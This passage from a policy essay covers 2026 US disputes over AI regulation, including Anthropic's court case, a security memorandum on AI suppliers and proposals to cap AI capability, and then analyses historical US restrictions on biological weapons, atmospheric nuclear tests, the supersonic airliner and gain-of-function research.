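On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of wide importance, as Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request was then still pending, and the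 designation remained in force.

Meanwhile Trump extended the policy to other suppliers. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which he signed on 5 June, tells national security agencies to make sure that no company can disable, degrade or secretly change an AI system they depend on. Agencies must end contracts with companies that show a repeated "pattern of conduct" against the policy, though they can grant exceptions for up to a year. The memorandum also requires AI systems to be reliable and controllable, bans unlawful surveillance, and orders an update of the Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the privacy group EPIC says that the memorandum pays only lip service to constitutional rights.

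The agencies that want to use AI are therefore also responsible for limiting its use, an arrangement close to the Atomic Energy Commission's dual mandate. The dispute may discourage other suppliers from setting limits, but the effect is uncertain. Anthropic says it has lost billions of dollars in business, yet investors bought its shares in the largest stock-market debut on record. A smaller company that depended on the Pentagon would find it much harder to refuse.

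### Proposals to slow down

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw AI far more capable than people, along with systems that have certain warning signs, and pause advanced development. It has not become law. The libertarian magazine *Reason* objected, in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), that the bill would cover existing systems. Casar has since prioritised a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

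The companies' leaders made proposals on 30 November. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and safety. It will also wait 14 days before using each new leading model to research more capable ones. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. A pause in training by one company evidently gains little time if its research and its competitors' work continue.

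OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise those limits only after showing that their safeguards are good enough. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Twenty months earlier, OpenAI was warning the White House about China's plans to overtake America.

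Self-interest may explain part of this, as Stigler's theory of regulation would predict. But a cap on ability would bind the leading companies first, while those behind could keep catching up, which makes the offer more credible. This is also its main weakness, because Chinese companies that did not accept the cap could catch up and then go past it. Everyone would also have to agree on how to measure ability. OpenAI suggested measuring how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), that this measure misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate.

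Congress could turn such proposals into law, but the election did not give Democrats enough seats to override a veto by Trump on their own. From January 2027 they will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. An override takes 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes, so they would need at least 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives. Fear of a rival can also be an argument for restriction, as with a limit on chip sales to China. That limit has better prospects because the leaders of both parties in the House support adding one to the annual defence bill.

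## Cases where leaders chose to restrict

If military demand, elections and competition for investment explain why leaders support dangerous technologies, leaders should restrict them mainly when those pressures are weak. Four American decisions allow a rough test. The United States stopped testing nuclear weapons in the air in 1963, gave up biological weapons in 1969, abandoned a supersonic airliner in 1971, and has twice withdrawn money from research that makes disease-causing microbes more dangerous.

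### Giving up biological weapons

In 1963 the biologist Matthew Meselson, then a summer consultant to the US arms control agency, visited Fort Detrick, the Army's biological weapons centre. A colonel showed him a building for making anthrax spores and told him they would be a cheaper strategic weapon than nuclear bombs. Meselson recalls in Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons* that he saw this as the best reason not to develop them. Few countries could afford nuclear weapons, so the United States would lose by introducing a cheap substitute.

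Suppose, with invented numbers, that the United States has a military strength of 100 and a poor country has 5. A weapon that anyone can afford then adds 20 to each. The United States goes from 20 times as strong to less than five times as strong (120 against 25). M, the part of the leader's total that measures the gain from staying ahead of a rival, is therefore negative even though the weapon works.

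Meselson also doubted that biological weapons were much use to a nuclear power. In April 1969 he told a Senate committee that an infection takes days to produce casualties and does no damage to missiles, so the victim could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. His testimony was published as *Behind the Nixon Policy for Chemical and Biological Warfare*. He thought biological weapons "useless and foolish" between nuclear powers, but said they had certain advantages for small, poor countries without nuclear weapons.

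That same month the defence secretary, Melvin Laird, asked for a review of chemical and biological weapons because he expected criticism of them to grow. In a summary, National Security Council staff concluded that the country had no coherent policy on either, and described biological agents as relatively uncontrollable, unreliable and inexpensive. President Nixon's science advisers recommended giving up all offensive biological weapons and destroying the stocks, according to Wampler (2001), *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs*.

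The National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969) records President Nixon's decision to renounce all biological warfare and keep only defensive research, including any work on offensive uses that defence required. On the same day he decided to keep chemical weapons for deterrence and retaliation, renouncing only their first use. That renunciation did not cover tear gas and herbicides, which American forces were using in Vietnam.

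Nixon's decision to give up biological weapons but keep chemical ones is good evidence that military value mattered more than public alarm. In the most notorious recent accident, in March 1968, nerve agent from a chemical weapons test in Utah apparently killed about 6,000 sheep, an average of some 30 miles from the test area. If Nixon had been responding mainly to visible harm, he would have had more reason to give up chemical weapons than biological ones.

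Nixon still expected political credit. The next day he told Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, to brief the White House staff on the decision and to stress that President Johnson could not have achieved it. Politicians can claim credit for a restriction, just as they can for a new factory, especially when they give up little by restricting.

The decision left open the status of toxins, poisons that living things make and chemists can sometimes synthesise. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep the right to use them, although they thought only one of the toxins in stock deserved further development. In February 1970 Nixon renounced all toxins. Meselson had written a paper on the issue, and he says Kissinger told him that Nixon cared only about the section on the president's authority and credibility. That section quoted a newspaper editorial asking how a president could renounce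 nerve gas and accept botulism. Meselson told this story decades later and gives himself a central role in it, but the low military value of toxins would have made it easy for Nixon to put his reputation first.

Britain had already proposed a treaty against biological weapons, and American support helped produce the 1972 convention. The treaty did not provide for routine inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme after signing it. The CIA also broke Nixon's rules by keeping a small stock of agents, including 100 grams of anthrax. Wampler thinks revelations like this probably contributed to Soviet suspicion. The United States could still deter an attack with nuclear weapons, so even Soviet cheating on this scale did not make it regret giving up its biological weapons.

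### Ending nuclear tests in the air

On 1 March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific released about two and a half times the energy the bomb's designers had predicted. Radioactive dust, or fallout, landed on inhabited islands and on a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died that September. Smaller amounts of fallout from such tests spread around the world. It contained strontium-90, which the body treats like calcium. Cows ate it with grass, children drank it in milk, and it collected in the children's bones and teeth.

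Few people could judge the danger of fallout for themselves until scientists measured it. In December 1958, scientists and volunteers in St Louis began asking parents to send in their children's milk teeth, and they eventually collected about 300,000. Louise Reiss, the doctor who directed the survey, reported in *Science* in 1961 that strontium-90 in the teeth had risen with the nuclear tests of the early 1950s, and parents learned that fallout had already reached their own children.

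Public concern took years to change policy. Adlai Stevenson, the Democratic candidate in the 1956 election, proposed ending hydrogen bomb tests and lost heavily to Eisenhower. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in November 1958 while they negotiated a treaty, but the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 and the next month exploded the most powerful bomb ever tested. The United States returned to testing in the air in April 1962. Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, later recalled that when he told the president that rain brought fallout to the ground, Kennedy looked out of the window and asked whether it was in the rain outside.

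The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 gave Kennedy and Khrushchev a stronger reason to reduce the tension between them. They would have preferred a treaty against all nuclear tests, but they could not agree on how to verify compliance. A test in the air releases radioactive debris that aircraft can collect far outside the country that conducted it. A small underground test produces tremors that 1960s instruments could not always distinguish from those of an earthquake, so the United States asked for at least seven inspections of suspicious sites a year. The Soviet Union, which feared spying, offered no more than three.

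Suppose a government gains 3 from a secret nuclear test if nobody notices and loses 5 if it is caught, because the other side starts testing again. If the chance of detection is 90 per cent, as it might be for a test in the air, cheating loses 4.2 on average. If the chance is only 20 per cent, as it might be for a small explosion underground, cheating gains 1.4. A government that expects its rival to reason this way will refuse to sign an underground test ban that lacks inspections.

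The Partial Test Ban Treaty allowed underground testing, so both sides could keep improving their weapons. The Joint Chiefs supported the treaty after Kennedy promised an active underground programme, well-funded weapons laboratories, better detection, and readiness to test in the air again if the Soviet Union cheated. Edward Teller opposed it anyway. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the treaty on 5 August 1963, and the Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19.

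Fallout fell sharply after the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, although France tested in the air until 1974 and China until 1980. The arms race did not slow, and the United States carried out about two-thirds of its 1,030 nuclear tests after 1963. The leaders had banned the tests that put strontium in children's milk and that each side could easily monitor, but allowed underground tests, which had most of the remaining military value. If underground tests had been useless, a complete ban would have been much easier to negotiate.

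### Abandoning the supersonic airliner

In November 1962 Britain and France agreed to build Concorde, an airliner that would fly at twice the speed of sound. The following June, a day after Pan American Airways announced that it had reserved several Concordes, President Kennedy committed the government to a bigger and faster American rival. He offered up to $750 million, as long as manufacturers paid at least a quarter of the development cost. Boeing won the contract in 1966, and the government's share of the cost later rose to 90 per cent.

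An aircraft flying faster than sound creates a shock wave, which people along its whole route hear as a sonic boom. In 1964 the government sent military jets over Oklahoma City to find out whether people would tolerate the booms. After 1,253 booms in six months, 27 per cent of residents told interviewers they could never learn to live with them. William Shurcliff, a physicist who had worked on patents for the Manhattan Project, founded the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom in 1967, according to Popular Science's *Supersonic jets want a comeback. But can Americans stand the boom?* He wrote to congressmen, mayors and newspaper editors in the evenings after work.

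The American supersonic airliner programme had the concentrated benefits that Olson's theory describes, mainly for Boeing, its unions and Washington state. But Shurcliff and other campaigners could tell voters across the country that the aircraft would disturb their homes. Economists objected that the public was paying for faster travel by people rich enough to afford the fares. In March 1971 the atmospheric physicist James McDonald told a House committee that the exhaust might thin the ozone layer and cause more skin cancer. That month the Senate voted 51 to 46 against further funding.

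Nixon had supported the airliner throughout. He received a critical report from a panel of scientists led by the physicist Richard Garwin, kept it secret and continued the programme. Garwin then testified against the aircraft in Congress. Nixon had accepted his science advisers' recommendation on biological weapons, which had no large industry or workforce behind them.

The American government had spent about $1 billion on supersonic airliners by the time the programme closed. Thousands of people lost their jobs, many of them around Seattle, where Boeing was already cutting its workforce because airlines were ordering fewer ordinary aircraft. Supporters had warned that the country would lose a valuable market to its rivals, and had forecast sales of about 500 of the American supersonic airliners by 1990.

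Supersonic airliners had almost no market. Britain and France spent more than £1 billion developing Concorde, several times their first estimate, and only 14 entered airline service, all with British Airways and Air France. The Soviet Union's Tu-144 carried passengers for about seven months. Boeing sold large numbers of the slower 747. Congress was partly lucky in its decision to stop funding an American supersonic airliner, because oil prices rose steeply from late 1973 and made fuel-hungry aircraft even harder to sell than critics had expected. But the gain from staying ahead of Concorde had been overestimated, like the value of closing the missile gap.

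Two years after the vote, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) banned civil supersonic flight over American land. The United States had no supersonic airliner by then, so the ban's commercial cost fell mainly on Concorde's makers. Now a Colorado company, Boom Supersonic, wants to sell a supersonic airliner. In June 2025 President Trump signed an order, "Leading the World in Supersonic Flight", directing the FAA to repeal the ban.

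On 2 July 2026, the FAA proposed a replacement for its ban on civil supersonic flight over land (DLA Piper, *Proposed FAA rule would allow civil supersonic flight over the United States*, 2026). The rule would let airliners fly faster than sound over land if the boom raised air pressure on the ground by no more than 0.11 pounds per square foot (Holland & Knight, 2026). Concorde's boom measured about 2 pounds per square foot. An aircraft can meet the limit by flying only slightly faster than sound at high altitude, so that warmer air below bends the shock wave upwards before it reaches the ground.

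Greenberg Traurig's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) reports that the public could comment until 17 August and that the FAA is due to set final noise standards by June 2027. In November the repeal was still a proposal. Popular Science objects that the FAA proposed it before anybody had tested how communities react to the new aircraft. NASA built an experimental jet, the X-59, partly to find out. According to The News International's *NASA's X-59 quiet supersonic jet crosses the US from California to Florida*, the jet produces a thump of about 75 decibels and had made more than 40 flights by November, but NASA had not yet flown it over communities to study their reactions. Quieter designs are a good reason to reconsider a ban that rested on noise. The return of an American manufacturer and renewed fear of foreign competition may explain why the government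 did not wait for the results.

### Withdrawing money from dangerous pathogen research

Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new ability, such as spreading more easily. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, altered bird flu so that it passed through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Supporters said such work would help them recognise dangerous strains in nature and prepare vaccines. Opponents feared that a laboratory might start a pandemic.

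Nobody knew how likely the flu experiments were to cause a pandemic. In 2014 Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated that each year of such work in one laboratory would cause between 2,000 and 1.4 million deaths on average, counting the small chance of a pandemic. Fouchier replied that his own laboratory would cause a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years. The United States has about 4 per cent of the world's people, so Lipsitch and Inglesby's range implies between 80 and 56,000 American deaths. A leader who accepted that range could therefore have had a reason to stop the work even if he counted only American deaths.

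In the summer of 2014, staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have been exposed to live anthrax, and workers found forgotten vials of smallpox at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research. After these mistakes, the Obama administration paused funding that October for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The NIH stopped 18 projects and later let several resume. The Trump administration lifted the pause in December 2017 and began reviewing the risks and benefits of each project instead. The reviewers approved two bird-flu projects, and the public learned of the approvals when *Science* reported them in 2019.

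Voters then lived through the Covid-19 pandemic. Scientists still disagree about whether the virus came from animals or from a laboratory in Wuhan, but in a 2023 YouGov poll about two-thirds of Americans thought it had come from a laboratory. In May 2025, Trump stopped federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" by executive order and told officials to write a permanent policy. The government suspended 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026).

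The permanent policy appeared on 28 July 2026, and the NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) called it the first explicit prohibition on such research. It bans federal funding for the research but not the research itself. According to Clemson University's *New U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), it covers any pathogen and lists seven kinds of result that make one more dangerous, including easier spread, resistance to treatment and the revival of an extinct agent. The ban also covers "mirror life", hypothetical microbes that are built from mirror images of the molecules in natural organisms and that immune systems might fail to recognise. An independent committee, rather than the funding agencies, will assess doubtful projects.

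The rules leave researchers uncertain about what they may do. Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter control, thinks the policy could prove too loose or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins, fears that it will discourage all research on infectious disease. Some of the suspended projects concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and responds to treatment, so they are unlikely to cause a sudden pandemic. RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) recommends objective criteria for deciding which experiments count as dangerous. The policy gave agencies 120 days, ending in November, to publish detailed guidance, and the 40 projects were to stay suspended in the meantime.

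Privately funded laboratories can still do the banned experiments, unless they also depend on federal grants. The 2025 order called for a strategy to limit such work, but Congress would have to pass a law to control it. Foreign laboratories can continue too, although the policy forbids sending federal research money to China. Because a pandemic would cross borders, an American restriction cannot remove the risk, and other countries may learn things that American scientists do not. Trump accepted these disadvantages for pathogen research in the same month that he told nuclear regulators to be less cautious. The difference is probably due partly to memories of the pandemic and partly to the fact that the restrictions affect a few university laboratories, which have much less political influence than the companies that build reactors and data centres.

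### Comparing the cases

| Restriction | Military value of what was given up | Harm visible to voters | Could rivals gain by continuing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests in the air, 1963 | Moderate, since many tests could move underground | High | Yes, but cheating was easy to detect |
| Biological weapons, 1969 | Low for a nuclear power | Low | Little against a nuclear power |
| Supersonic airliner, 1971 | Low | High | Officials expected so, but rivals lost money |
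| Pathogen research, 2014 | Low, mainly defensive | Low | Possibly, in science and medicine |
| Pathogen research, 2025–26 | Low, mainly defensive | High after Covid-19 | Possibly, in science and medicine |

The military part of the explanation fits these cases best, because none of the restrictions required the United States to give up something its armed forces thought essential. Visible harm helped to stop the supersonic airliner and atmospheric nuclear tests, much as rising electricity bills later turned states against tax breaks for data centres. But the United States restricted biological weapons in 1969 even though few voters had seen any harm from them.

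The American supersonic airliner is the hardest case for the explanation. Congress stopped the programme even though rivals had already started building, thousands of jobs depended on it, and supporters warned of lost exports. Nixon backed it, as the explanation predicts, but he needed Congress to approve the money, and most members had no Boeing factory in their state. The explanation considers only the leader's incentives, so it can miss a decision that several people have to share. It also fails to explain the Soviet biological weapons programme, which had little military value.

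Scientists contributed to all four American decisions. They measured the strontium in teeth, doubted the value of anthrax as a weapon, campaigned against sonic booms and warned of laboratory accidents. But other scientists, such as Teller and Fouchier, argued against restrictions, and Nixon's rejection of Garwin's report shows that leaders can reject good advice. Scientific advice seems to have worked best when it reached a leader who had little to lose by following it, or when scientists took it to Congress and the public.

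Being able to check a rival's behaviour also mattered. The superpowers largely kept to the ban on nuclear tests in the air, which each could monitor from outside the other's territory. The Soviet Union broke the ban on biological weapons, which nobody could monitor from outside. Negotiators later tried to add inspections to the 1972 convention, but in 2001 the Bush administration rejected their plan because it doubted that inspections would catch cheats and wanted to protect business secrets. A country can more easily give up a weapon without checks if the weapon has low military value, but it still needs checks if it wants a rival to give it up too.

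It is harder to tell how much the leaders' personal judgement mattered. Given the same advice as Nixon, another president might also have ended the US biological weapons programme, but perhaps later or without renouncing toxins. Kennedy and Khrushchev had come close to nuclear war the year before they agreed to the 1963 test ban, and their successors might not have felt the same urgency.

Four cases can't show how often these conditions lead to restriction. If 70 per cent of dangerous technologies had little military value, four chosen at random would all have little military value about 24 per cent of the time, even if military value had no effect on policy. These four were also chosen because they ended in restriction. A fair test would include technologies with little military value that governments supported anyway, such as coal power. Coal smoke kills people who never chose the risk,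 and many governments still subsidise coal power, largely to protect jobs and keep energy cheap.

Comparing decisions by the same leader helps a little, because the leader's character and the state of the world stay the same. Nixon gave up biological weapons but not chemical ones, Kennedy stopped nuclear tests in the air but not underground, and Trump tightened the rules on pathogens while loosening them on reactors. In each pair, the leader restricted the activity with weaker military or commercial demand. But hindsight makes it easy to misjudge how strong the pressures were at the time. Concorde now looks like a rival that America could safely have ignored, but Kennedy was willing to spend $750 million to beat it.
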